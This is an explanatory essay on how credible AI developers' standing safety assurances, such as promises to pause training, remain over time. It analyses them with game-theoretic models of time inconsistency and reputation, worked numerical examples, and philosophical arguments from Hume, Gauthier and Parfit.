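# The credibility of long-term assurances that AI developers and overseers give to outside parties

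## What a standing assurance is and why time weakens it

A standing assurance is a promise to an outside party, with no early end date, about what the promisor will or will not do. States have long given each other such promises about borders, weapons and mutual defence. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now give them to governments, rivals and the public. So do the overseers of AI development, meaning the government offices, regulators, boards and outside evaluators that supervise it. Anyone who relies on such a promise has to judge how credible it still is years later, when the people who made it may have left or stopped thinking about it.

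An assurance has five parts: the promisor, who gives it; the recipient, who may rely on it; the content, which is what the promisor will do or not do; the trigger, which is the event that makes it fall due; and the duration, which is how long it runs. Real promises often leave some of these unclear. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, names the promisors. The strictest commitment is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. That content is fairly clear, but the trigger is less clear because the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". The text has no end date, though the companies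 reserve the right to let their approaches "evolve" and promise to explain publicly when they do. The text also doesn't name a recipient to whom the companies owe these commitments.

Suppose a developer sincerely promises governments, rivals and the public that it will stop training its models if its safeguards fall short. Ten years later, the managers who made the promise have left, but nobody has withdrawn it and it is still on the company's website. Then the safeguards fall short. This case is only partly invented. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause under similar conditions.

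### Forecasts, policies, threats, contracts and guarantees

If the developer had written only that it expected to stop, it would have made a forecast, which can turn out wrong without anyone breaking a promise. If it had written that its policy is to stop, it would have described its current practice, which it could change the next day without going back on its word.

A promise gives the recipient a claim on the promisor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that the recipient gains temporary authority over what the promisor does in the matter. It also describes T. M. Scanlon's view that a promisor who has deliberately assured someone must perform unless that person consents to release it or there is a special justification. On either view, the developer cannot simply release itself. When the recipient is "the public",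 it is harder to say who could release the developer, because nobody has clear standing to consent or complain on the public's behalf.

*Credible Commitments*, a text on threats and promises, points out that a threat burdens its maker when it fails to sway the other side, while a promise does so when it succeeds. A government whose threat deters an attack never has to carry it out, but a developer whose assurance has calmed its regulators has already had the benefit and may still have to do what it promised.

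A contract is a promise that a court will enforce. Common-law courts have generally required "consideration", something of value given in exchange for the promise, and a promise made to the public on a website will often lack it. Someone who relied on that promise and suffered a loss may therefore have a moral complaint but no legal claim.

The word "guarantee" usually signals a stronger commitment than "assurance". *Ukraine’s Security Guarantees*, a report from the Razumkov Centre, a Ukrainian think tank, describes guarantees as commitments that states normally write into legally binding treaties, and assurances as political declarations. According to CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, the United States and Britain would offer Ukraine only assurances in the talks that led to the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, because to them "guarantee" implied a commitment to use military force. But even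 a guarantee doesn't make performance certain. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which the Razumkov Centre notes many regard as the most reliable guarantee in existence, requires each ally to take only the action it "deems necessary". Legal form changes the odds that a promisor will perform, but the recipient still has to estimate those odds.

### Sincere, credible, kept

An assurance is sincere if, when giving it, the promisor intends to keep it. Its credibility is the probability that a well-informed recipient should assign to the promisor keeping it if the trigger occurs. Whether the promisor keeps it is a fact about what happens later. People often confuse these three things, usually by treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

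A promise can be sincere without being credible. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his captive go. The captive would gladly promise not to inform on him, and may mean it. But both men know that once the captive is free, nothing will hold him to his word, and they may search desperately for a way to make the promise believable without finding one.

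A credible promise can still fail by chance. If a recipient has good grounds to put the odds that a promise will be kept at nine in ten, about one such promise in ten will fail, and the failure alone doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. A sincere promise can also fail, as when a developer's founders sincerely promise to stop training but their successors continue. Conversely, managers who never intended to stop may do so because their model is losing money by the time the trigger comes.

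A promise whose trigger has never occurred has been neither kept nor broken. Twenty years without a breach may therefore include no test of whether the promisor would perform.

### Why the best plan stops being the best

The developer's difficulty would exist even if its managers never changed. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a paper about economic policy. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. To discourage building, it announces that it will never pay for dams. But once the houses stand, protecting them is the better course, and the government will build the dams. People expect this, so they build the houses despite the announcement.

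Patents are a closer match for an assurance. A government promises inventors a period of protection to encourage them to invent. Once an invention exists, it is most efficient to let everyone use it. A government that always did what was best from that day forward would therefore cancel every patent, and soon there would be few new inventions.

Economists call this time inconsistency: a plan that is best when announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott give the two-period version in symbols. A policymaker chooses $\pi_1$ and later $\pi_2$; the public chooses $x_1$ and later $x_2$, following reaction rules $X_1$ and $X_2$; and everyone agrees on a measure of success $S$. Because people look ahead, what they do in the first period depends on what they expect in the second. The best plan made at the outset therefore sets $\pi_2$ so that

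$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0$$

The first two terms are the effects of the later policy from the second period onward. The last product is its effect on what people did earlier in anticipation of it. By the second period $x_1$ has already happened, so a policymaker who chooses afresh drops that product and reaches a different answer, unless the later policy had no influence on earlier behaviour or that behaviour made no difference to success.

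For the developer, $\pi_2$ is the choice between stopping and training on, and $x_1$ is whatever outsiders did because of the promise, such as a regulator holding back, a rival slowing down, or a researcher taking the job. The last product was the reason for making the promise, but it has dropped out of the calculation by the time the promise falls due.

Suppose outsiders' trust is worth 10 to the developer today, and stopping training in ten years will lose it 6. To keep things simple, suppose also that the trigger for stopping is certain to occur then. The developer weighs later payoffs by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the worth of a payoff one year later compared with the same payoff now. With a factor of 0.9, a payoff ten years away counts for 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, of its value now. The future loss of 6 therefore counts as about 2.1 today, and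 a promise that outsiders believed and the developer kept would be worth about 7.9 to it. After ten years, though, the developer has already had the benefit of their trust. It can now either stop and lose 6 or continue and lose nothing, so it continues training. Outsiders who can work this out don't trust the promise in the first place, and the developer ends up with 0 instead of 7.9.

That last outcome is an equilibrium, since each party does the best it can given what the others do, and everyone's expectations are correct. It is also worse for the developer than the 7.9, and worse for the outsiders, who would have valued the stop. Kydland and Prescott find the same pattern in monetary policy. A central authority that is free to choose afresh each time produces too much inflation, and because the public expects the inflation, it does not lower unemployment.

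The developer would face the same temptation without discounting, since a factor of 1 would make the two outcomes 4 and 0. But discounting does make distant promises easy to give, which is some reason to be wary of a company that gives them freely.

The problem can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. Kydland and Prescott say that their policymaker is not short-sighted, and that the problem arises even when society agrees on one fixed goal. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, calls this the surprising part, because people have always complained about greedy despots, but here the problem arises in a society of identical households. A private developer is a harder case, since its interests and the public's can diverge from the start.

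The two-period model leaves out reputation, because it ends with the second choice and the promisor has no later audience whose trust it could lose. If the developer had more promises to make afterwards, breaking this one would make people less likely to trust them.

Outsiders may also be unsure what sort of developer they face. Game theorists call a hidden trait that shapes how a player will act the player's "type". A commitment type always keeps its promises, even when doing so is against its interests. Suppose informed outsiders put the chance that the developer is a commitment type at 30 per cent, and any other developer in its position would break the assurance by continuing to train. The credibility of the assurance is then 0.3, however it is worded.

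### The advantage of tying one's own hands

A developer in this position would gain by removing its own ability to choose later. Schelling had argued two decades before Kydland and Prescott that the power to bind oneself can be a strength. In his example, a man wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows this. The man makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He truly will not go higher, so the seller can only accept his limit or lose the sale.

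The buyer in that example gives up options to gain an advantage over someone else, but doing so in a promise serves both sides. Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. This right is useful because it is hard to borrow money if nobody can sue you. A lawsuit is a burden when it comes, but the possibility of one is what made the loan available. By the same logic, a developer that could give someone else the power to halt its training would have something to offer in exchange for trust, and it would have much less to offer if it kept all its options open.

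Schelling did not think such devices were easy to find. The seller in his story might find the third party and pay him a modest sum to cancel the bet. A commitment has no effect on the other side if they can't see it, and one that is too rigid can leave both sides stuck. A developer, for example, could have to halt over a test that had become obsolete years before. Schelling also imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. AI developers do not live in such a culture, so a sentence on a website binds them only to the extent that something else backs it.

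### What can stand behind the sentence, and what wears it away

Four things can lead a developer to keep a promise to stop when the trigger comes. The first is continued self-interest. Stopping may still suit the developer, for instance because an unsafe model would drive away its own customers, and in that case the promise was hardly needed. The second is reputation, meaning what others believe about the developer's future conduct because of its past conduct. The third is a settled disposition among the people in charge to keep their word, so that they stop because the company said it would. David Hume, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on this, thought that interest came first in the history of promising and that moral feeling joined it later. The fourth is a binding device, an arrangement that makes breaking the promise impossible or harmful to the developer, whatever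 it later wants. Thomas Hobbes would have favored this last one, since he held that words alone are too weak to restrain ambition and greed without the fear of some coercive power.

Two things can weaken a promise over ten years. One is replacement, a change in who controls the promisor. The disposition to keep a promise belongs to particular people and is lost when they leave. Kydland and Prescott observe that the public adjusts its expectations as soon as an administration changes. It can do so because everyone can see an election. Outsiders may not see that a board has a new majority, or that a new head of research thinks the old safety promises were naive, so the recipient goes on trusting the promisor after the people disposed to keep the promise have gone.

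The other is inattention. The developer's safeguards fall short and training continues because nobody responsible for checking remembers the promise. This is a lapse, in which nobody notices that an assurance has fallen due. It differs from a decision to break the promise, although the recipient sees much the same thing in either case. Self-interest, reputation and good character all work by influencing somebody's decision, and in a lapse nobody makes one. A binding device can still work if it operates automatically or if someone outside the company is watching for the trigger.

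## Repeated dealings and reputation: when a promisor has reason to keep its word

Suppose now that the developer deals with outsiders for many years and benefits from their trust each year. When they trust it, regulators inspect it less often, governments buy from it, and researchers take its jobs. Unlike the developer in the two-period model, it has something to lose by breaking its word.

### When everyone knows the promisor's motives

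Suppose the developer gains $b$ each year that outsiders trust it. In any such year, the trigger occurs with probability $q$, and keeping the assurance then costs the developer $c$. If the developer ever breaks the assurance, nobody trusts it again. The developer discounts next year's payoffs by the factor $\delta$.

Write $V$ for the value of the developer's position at the start of a year if outsiders trust it and it always keeps its word. It expects $b-qc$ this year and will be in the same position next year, so

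$$V=b-qc+\delta V, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V=\frac{b-qc}{1-\delta}$$

When the trigger occurs, the developer already has this year's $b$. If it keeps its word, it pays $c$ and carries on with a future worth $\delta V$. If it breaks its word, it pays nothing and has no trust left to draw on. It therefore keeps the assurance as long as $c\le\delta V$. Putting in the value of $V$ and solving for $c$ gives

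$$c\le\frac{\delta b}{1-\delta+\delta q}$$

With $b=1$, $\delta=0.95$ and $q=0.02$, which means a trigger about once in fifty years, the ceiling is about 13.8. The developer will give up at most about fourteen years' worth of the benefits of trust to keep its word. The ceiling depends heavily on patience and on how often the trigger occurs. A discount factor of 0.99 raises it to 33.2, and one of 0.9 lowers it to 7.6. With the original discount factor and a trigger one year in ten, it is only about 6.6, because the developer must make the sacrifice more often, which reduces the value of the future that keeping its word protects.

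Recipients sometimes punish a breach this severely. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) gives the example of the bank First Boston, whose head promised high bonuses in the early 1990s and then paid less. Many key staff, including people who had spent their whole careers at First Boston, left for its rival Merrill Lynch.

The incentive to keep an assurance fails when the stake on a single occasion is very large. The most the developer can lose by breaking its word is the future benefit of being trusted, which at a discount factor of 0.95 is worth 19 even if the trigger never comes again. If keeping the assurance means losing 100, the developer will break it, even if it has kept a dozen assurances with smaller stakes. A more patient developer would break it too, because as $\delta$ approaches 1, the largest loss it will accept to keep its word approaches $b/q$, here 50,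 which is what it collects on average between one trigger and the next.

A promise to stop training a dangerous model may well involve a stake of this size. The developer makes the promise when stopping is hypothetical, but has to keep it while training its most valuable model. Finishing that model might even make the developer so strong that it no longer needed anyone's trust. It would then lose nothing by breaking the promise, so even a small $c$ would give it reason to do so.

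The condition also assumes that recipients see every breach and never forgive one. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves a similar result for two parties who carry out a contract repeatedly. Above a certain discount factor, the fear of permanently losing cooperation makes both comply. The proof requires that both parties are certain to learn of any violation and that each believes the other would stop cooperating in response. A government that depends on a developer's models may be unable to stop dealing with the developer permanently. If outsiders withhold their trust for only five years after a breach, the ceiling in the example falls from 13.8 to about 4.

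A known end date weakens a developer's reason to keep its word even more. Suppose everyone knows that the dealings will end after year 20, and that outsiders trust the developer only in years when they expect it to keep its word. In year 20 there is no later trust to protect, so the developer would break the assurance if the trigger occurred. Outsiders foresee this and don't trust it that year, however well it has behaved. Keeping its word in year 19 would therefore gain the developer nothing in year 20, so outsiders don't trust it in year 19 either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to year 1, so outsiders never trust the developer at all.

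A standing assurance has no end date, so in theory this argument doesn't apply to it. But a sale or a bankruptcy could still end the dealings, as could a belief among the managers that AI will soon change the world so much that today's reputations won't matter. An uncertain end is much less harmful than a known one. If the dealings have a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, the developer's effective discount factor falls from 0.95 to about 0.90, and the ceiling falls from 13.8 to 7.8.

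Another weakness of this model is that a good record gives outsiders no more reason to trust the developer. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in their survey of the field, *Reputations in Repeated Games*, point out that after any number of years of good conduct the parties face exactly the same game as on the first day. Trust is one equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which nobody ever trusts the developer and it never keeps its word. To explain why a record should persuade anyone, a model has to assume that recipients are unsure about something the record could reveal.

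### When recipients are unsure what kind of promisor they face

Mailath and Samuelson use an example they call the product-choice game. A firm deals with a long line of customers, each of whom buys once. Each customer chooses between a customised product, which is worth having only if the firm makes a high effort, and a safer standard one. At the same time, the firm chooses high or low effort. In each cell of the table, the firm's payoff comes first.

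| | Customer buys customised | Customer buys standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes high effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm makes low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

High effort represents keeping an assurance, and buying the customised product represents relying on it. Whatever the customer does, the firm earns 1 more by making low effort. If $p$ is the probability of high effort, the customer gets $3p$ on average from the customised product and $1+p$ from the standard one, so she relies on the firm only if she thinks $p$ is at least a half. In a single dealing, the firm makes low effort, the customer buys the standard product, and each gets 1. Both would be better off with high effort and the customised product, which would give the firm 2 and the customer 3.

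Suppose customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm is a commitment type, which always chooses high effort. Otherwise it is an ordinary firm with the payoffs in the table. An ordinary firm could imitate the commitment type for ever, and we can work out the lowest payoff it could get by doing so.

Take a period in which the customer doubts the firm and buys standard. She does so only because she puts the probability of high effort at a half or less. She and every later customer then see high effort. By Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, their belief $\mu$ that they face a commitment type becomes

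$$\mu'=\frac{\mu}{\Pr(\text{high effort})}\ge 2\mu$$

Every doubt that proves wrong therefore at least doubles the belief, from 1 per cent to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. In the other periods the belief cannot fall, since a commitment type always makes high effort. There can be at most six periods of doubt, whenever they come, because after six the belief is above a half and no later customer has reason to doubt.

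The imitating firm earns 0 in those periods and 2 in all the others. It does worst if all the doubts come at the beginning, when payoffs count most. Its average discounted payoff is then $2\delta^6$, which is 1.47 with a discount factor of 0.95 and 1.88 with 0.99. No equilibrium can give an ordinary firm less than this, because it could always switch to imitating. Without the 1 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which it earns only 1 in every period.

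The argument comes from *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg 1989), which proves in general that a very patient player earns nearly as much as if it could bind itself in advance to the action of its choice. The starting belief hardly matters to such a player. If customers gave the commitment type a chance of only one in a million, they could be surprised nineteen times before they stopped doubting, which is a small delay in a long enough relationship. An impatient firm loses too much during the delay. With a discount factor below about 0.89, its guaranteed payoff is less than 1, which it could have had anyway.

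Customers come to expect high effort, but they needn't come to believe that the firm is a commitment type. If an ordinary firm would also make high effort every time, they can't learn from high effort which kind of firm they face. The probability they assign to the commitment type can stay at 1 per cent forever, even while they all rely on the firm. An ordinary firm behaves well because one lapse would reveal that it is ordinary, and it will stop when the stake is large enough. A recipient who has watched a developer keep its word for years may be right to expect the same at the usual stakes, and still know very little about what the developer would do at much higher ones.

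Slight doubt about motives also prevents the unravelling that a known end would otherwise cause. Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed this in 1982 for a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors and wants a reputation for fighting them. As Mailath and Samuelson describe these models, the store keeps up the costly conduct in all but a fairly small number of final periods. In the product-choice game, with exactly 100 dealings and no discounting, unravelling leaves the firm with a payoff of 1 per dealing, or 100 in all. If customers see a 1 per cent chance that the firm is the commitment type, it can count on a payoff of 2 in at least 94 dealings, or 188. An ordinary firm will still make low effort in the last dealing, so a perfect record is little reassurance to someone who deals with it near the end.

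### When outsiders see conduct only imperfectly

Customers in this example see how hard the firm worked, but people who rely on a developer's safety promise usually see less direct evidence, such as a published test result or a leak to a newspaper.

Mailath and Samuelson handle this with relative entropy, a measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. If the firm imitates the commitment type for ever, the customers' total expected forecasting error cannot exceed $-\log\mu$, which is 4.6 when $\mu$, the probability they first give to that type, is 1 per cent. When effort is visible, each period of doubt adds at least $\log 2$, or 0.69, to this total, so there can again be no more than six of them. The limit is looser if customers see only a good or a bad result, with a good one following high effort two times in three and low effort one time in three. A period of doubt may then add as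 little as 0.057, and the formula allows for about 81 of them on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, the guaranteed payoff falls below the 1 that the firm can get anyway. The discount factor must be about 0.999 to bring the guarantee back up to 1.84.

A promisor can still build a reputation when outsiders see only noisy signs of its conduct, though it needs to be far more patient. But the reputation may not last. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that if the promisor is in fact ordinary, outsiders who see only noisy signs will eventually become almost certain that it is.

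The proof works by contradiction. Suppose recipients always gave real weight to the possibility of a commitment type. They must then have come to expect an ordinary promisor to behave just like one, since otherwise they would eventually have been able to tell the two apart from the signs. Expecting good conduct from both types, they would attribute a bad result to chance and keep relying on the promisor. The promisor would eventually realize that bad results no longer made recipients rely on it less, and it would start to cheat. Recipients who can follow the same reasoning would expect it to cheat, which contradicts the starting assumption.

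This is consistent with the payoff guarantee, which concerns the value of the whole relationship as the promisor sees it on the first day, when the distant future counts for very little. In the example with noisy results, Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria in which a patient firm expects at the outset to average more than 1¾, yet is almost certain to end up making low effort forever while customers buy standard. This slow decay may not matter much to the promisor, but it matters a good deal to a recipient who relies on the assurance in its fifteenth year. Mailath and Samuelson give a related reason for taking the long run seriously, which is that someone studying a relationship often doesn't know how old it is.

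The theorem gives no timetable, so that recipient cannot use it to judge whether fifteen years is long. It also assumes that the promisor's character is fixed, and *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) lists models in which a reputation lasts because the promisor's type can change. Still, this research generally suggests that reputation is an imperfect substitute for a binding commitment. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) cites an earlier result that long-run reputational incentives generally cannot fully replace commitment.

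### Promisors who are always tempted

These arguments rely heavily on the commitment type, and it is fair to ask whether any AI developer is one. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2019) uses a model without commitment types. Every promisor in it would gain by betraying the people who trust it, and promisors differ only in how much. A promisor gets 0 if nobody trusts it, 1 if it betrays trust, and $1-\theta$ if it honours trust, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1 and measures its temptation to betray. Recipients see everything that has happened before, but they don't know $\theta$.

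Let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability of good conduct at which a recipient is willing to trust, and $\theta_{\min}$ the smallest temptation that recipients think possible. Pei shows that the most a very patient promisor can earn in equilibrium is

$$(1-\gamma\theta)\times\frac{1-\theta_{\min}}{1-\gamma\theta_{\min}}$$

The first factor is what the promisor would earn if it could bind itself in the way that suits it best. The second is a penalty that arises because nobody in this setting is fully trustworthy. Suppose a promisor has a temptation of 0.6, and recipients gain as much from a kept promise as they lose from a broken one, so that $\gamma$ is a half. If everyone knew its temptation, it could earn at most 0.4. If recipients think the temptation might be as low as 0.2, it can earn up to 0.62. If the lowest value they think possible is 0.5, it can earn up to 0.47. For a very patient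 promisor, the limit doesn't depend on how likely recipients think the lowest value is, as long as they don't rule it out.

The promisor earns the extra partly by betraying trust. Suppose recipients also think the temptation might be as high as 0.8, which puts this promisor's 0.6 in the middle of the range. In the equilibria where promisors do best, it honours trust in about 44 per cent of periods, betrays it in another 44 per cent, and is not trusted in the rest (these shares give earlier periods more weight). Recipients' gains and losses cancel out. Pei also finds that in these equilibria every type's behaviour depends on what has happened before, and that even the least tempted promisor sometimes breaks its word. Without commitment types, his model cannot rule out equilibria in which promisors do badly, so the high payoff is not guaranteed.

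A developer may well be tempted to break an explicit promise and still be unwilling to do it. Fudenberg and his colleagues allow for this by including an honest type of promisor, which chooses its promises strategically but never breaks one. In each period the promisor privately learns its costs, announces what it will do, and acts. Later recipients see only whether it did what it announced.

An honest promisor may not benefit from its honesty if recipients believe that ambitious promises mostly come from opportunists. It will then make only modest promises, which sustains the belief. In one equilibrium of Fudenberg and colleagues' example, both honest and opportunistic firms announce low effort forever and customers never trust them. A small chance that high effort is the firm's only option removes this problem, because honest firms will then sometimes promise high effort and customers will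 no longer take such a promise as a sign of dishonesty. A patient firm is then guaranteed nearly the payoff it would get by binding itself.

The promisor in this model speaks after it has learned its own costs, and only about what it will do next. A developer giving a standing assurance lacks that advantage. Fudenberg and colleagues think it unrealistic for a promisor to commit itself over future contingencies that are hard to describe in advance, and much of a standing assurance about AI concerns such contingencies. A developer can keep every short promise of the kind in the model and still be unable to keep a long-term one.

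### Recipients who look ahead, and promisors who answer to several of them

Each customer in the product-choice game buys only once, whereas governments and rival developers deal with a promisor for decades. Mailath and Samuelson report that reputation is less powerful in such long relationships, and that the results get weaker as recipients become more patient.

But a patient recipient has to consider how the promisor will react to being trusted. In an example that the survey adapts from Klaus Schmidt, a promisor who behaves well and a recipient who responds openly get 10 each. A guarded response gives the recipient 9 and hurts the promisor. The recipient thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the promisor is ordinary, a 10 per cent chance that it always behaves well, and a 10 per cent chance that it is an enforcer. An enforcer behaves well as long as the recipient is guarded every other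 period, and turns hostile for good if the recipient departs from that pattern. Following the pattern gives the recipient about 9.5 on average. Departing from it gives 10 nine times in ten and at most 1 otherwise, or about 9.1 on average. So the recipient stays guarded half the time, even though it is quite sure that the promisor will behave well in every period if the recipient follows the pattern.

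A regulator might similarly be confident that a developer will keep its word under present supervision, yet refuse to relax that supervision because it has never seen how the developer behaves when supervision is lighter. *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) shows that some noise can help. If the promisor sees the recipient's moves only imperfectly, it will sometimes misread them. Over time these errors will trigger every part of the promisor's strategy, and the recipient will learn how the promisor responds in each case. A promisor who is much more patient than the recipient can then secure the benefits of commitment again.

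Developers also give assurances to several parties at once, which can strengthen their reason to keep their word under the keep-or-break condition. If three parties each give the developer 1 a year, and all three would stop trusting it after a breach, it has three times as much to lose as it would with one. For a single act owed to all of them, such as stopping a training run, the ceiling rises from 13.8 to 41.3.

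But a reputation shared across several relationships can also be a burden, as *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) shows in a model of bargaining. A central party has a dispute with each of two others, and in each dispute the side that gives way gets the smaller share. Any party may be a stubborn type that never gives way, and the central party is stubborn in both disputes or in neither. Everyone can see who gives way, so if the central party does so in one dispute, it reveals that it isn't stubborn, and in equilibrium it immediately gives way in the other.

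Suppose each dispute is over a sum of 1, and whoever gives way gets 0.25. The chance of being stubborn is 40 per cent for the strong opponent, 20 per cent for the central party and 10 per cent for the weak opponent. If the disputes were separate, the central party could expect 0.25 from the strong opponent and 0.5 from the weak one, or 0.75 in total. When they are linked, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's formulas give it a total of only 0.5. It loses its whole advantage over the weak opponent because its reputation for toughness is now tied to a dispute with someone tougher. In their model, linking the disputes never makes the central party better off.

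The stubborn type in this model holds out for a share of the money rather than to keep a promise, but the inference that others draw from a concession probably carries over to assurances. If one government persuades a developer to relax an assurance, the others will ask whether the developer would relax theirs too, and the developer will know that they are asking. Keeping the terms private may not help much. When Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser let the other opponent see only that the parties have settled, and not who gave way, the news alone can still lead the central party to concede immediately. The historical evidence on states' reputations bears on whether real governments draw such inferences from one case to another.

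### A long clean record when the trigger has never occurred

In the product-choice game, every dealing shows customers the firm's effort. The six-surprise argument needs this, because customers who doubt the firm must find out that they were wrong. Mailath and Samuelson give a variant, the purchase game, in which the customer first decides whether to buy at all, and the firm chooses its effort only if she buys. Suspicious customers can therefore stay away for ever without learning anything about the firm, and there is an equilibrium in which the firm earns 0 even though it might be a commitment type. Levine and Fudenberg had already warned that their result needs adjusting when recipients cannot distinguish between different strategies from what they see.

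A standing assurance with a rare trigger has the same gap. Until the trigger occurs, an honest developer and a dishonest one have identical records. If the trigger has a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year, there is a 67 per cent chance that it won't occur in twenty years, whether or not the developer is honest. If outsiders initially saw a 30 per cent chance that the developer was a commitment type, they should still put it at 30 per cent after twenty years without the trigger. Celentani and colleagues make the general point that a player can hardly demonstrate a strategy of rewards and punishments unless it occasionally has to carry them out.

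When tests do occur, how much they reveal depends on what it costs the developer to keep its assurance. If an ordinary developer would bear any cost up to 13.8, then keeping the assurance at a cost of 5 does not distinguish it from a commitment type, and the probability that the developer is a commitment type stays at 30 per cent. Passing a harder test, which an ordinary developer would pass half the time, raises that probability to 46 per cent, and passing three such tests raises it to 77 per cent. A single test at a cost of 100, which no ordinary developer in the example would bear, would show whether the developer is a commitment type.

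All this assumes that recipients know whether the trigger has occurred. Under the Seoul commitments the companies set the thresholds themselves, and a company that crossed one and said nothing would have the same public record as one that never came near it. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a promisor who can easily erase past actions from its record. There a long good record can signal honesty, because an opportunist must keep choosing the more burdensome action to build one. Even so, an opportunist misbehaves with some probability at every stage. The model measures length by the number of burdensome actions on the record, and a developer whose assurance has never fallen due has none, however many years have passed.

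Quiet years show that the developer hasn't lost the trust it enjoys, so it still has whatever incentive the keep-or-break condition gives it. A recipient can check that incentive directly by comparing what trust is now worth to the developer with what the developer would give up by keeping the assurance. Suppose stopping meant giving up 10 when the developer made its promise and means giving up 40 now, while trust is still worth 1 a year. An ordinary developer would have stopped in the first year and will not stop in the twentieth, though its record is equally clean in both.

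## Whether it is rational to keep an assurance once nothing more can be gained from it

Reputation gives a developer a reason to keep its word only while it still has trust to lose. Suppose it has already had the benefit of its assurance, nobody can punish it, and nobody it deals with in future will learn what it did. Most people would say it still has a moral duty to keep its word. Some philosophers have argued that keeping it would also be rational, even for a promisor that cares only about its own interests. If they are right, a recipient could rely on such a promisor without hoping that it is a commitment type.

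### Two farmers and a hitchhiker

David Hume described the difficulty in *Of the obligation of promises*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by working on the two harvests together, but neither feels any kindness towards the other. The neighbour doesn't expect the first farmer to return the help, so he stays at home. The first farmer does the same the next day, and both lose their harvests. Hume's remedy was reputation. A person who says "I promise" exposes himself to "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks his word.

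*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) describes a case where that remedy is unavailable. The farmer whose crop ripens first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet anyone from the community again. Once he has had his neighbour's help, returning it would only leave him worse off. The neighbour knows this and doesn't help, so the farmer harvests alone, although he would have done better by getting help and returning it.

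Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a case with higher stakes. A man's car breaks down in the desert, and he promises the only other driver a large reward for taking him home. He can't pay until they arrive, and by then paying will only make him worse off. He never does what is worse for him and can't lie convincingly, so the driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him there. Philosophers now call this case Parfit's hitchhiker.

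### Gauthier's argument

Gauthier uses the word "assurance" rather than "promise" because he wants to leave moral duty aside and ask only what is rational for someone whose aim is that his own life go as well as possible. His argument about the retiring farmer has five steps:

1. The farmer does best by giving a sincere assurance, because he is a poor deceiver and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity.
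2. To give a sincere assurance, he must intend to keep it and believe that he will.
3. If he knows that he is rational, he can believe this only if he expects to have sufficient reason to keep it when the time comes.
4. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes his life go best, counting both the actions it leads to and the actions it makes possible.
5. A way of deliberating that leads him to return the help also makes the sincere assurance possible, and the two together leave him better off than if he had given no assurance.

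Returning the help is therefore rational, even though it makes his life go worse from that moment on.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that we should judge ways of deliberating rather than single actions. An opponent can agree that the farmer would benefit from believing he has good reason to return the help, and still call the belief false. On this view, the farmer would do well to make himself irrational. Gauthier, who suggests that Parfit may hold this view, replies that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating. He sees no reason to accept such an account when there is another on which good reasoning serves the farmer's aim.

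A promisor who reasons in Gauthier's way will still break some assurances. Suppose a man promises to meet someone tomorrow, come what may, but has forgotten that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He would have done better to promise nothing, so Gauthier calls the assurance foolish and lets him break it. MacIntosh (2022) lists this limit among Gauthier's premises: it is never rational to act on an intention if doing so would leave one worse off than never having formed it. But if a buyer offers $100 for something its owner would have sold for $50, he should pay in full, provided it is worth that much to him. He could have offered less, but he is still better off than if he had made no offer. Nobody would sell to a buyer who paid only if he still thought his offer was the best he could have made.

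In the two-period example, the developer gained 10 from outsiders' trust and would lose 6 by stopping training. Under Gauthier's test it should stop, because it would still end up with 4, compared with 0 if it had never given the assurance. If it would lose 40 by stopping, it should carry on training. The most it should give up to keep the assurance is therefore the 10 it has already gained from trust. A developer concerned for its reputation also has a limit, but that limit depends on what it will gain from trust in future, which in this example is nothing.

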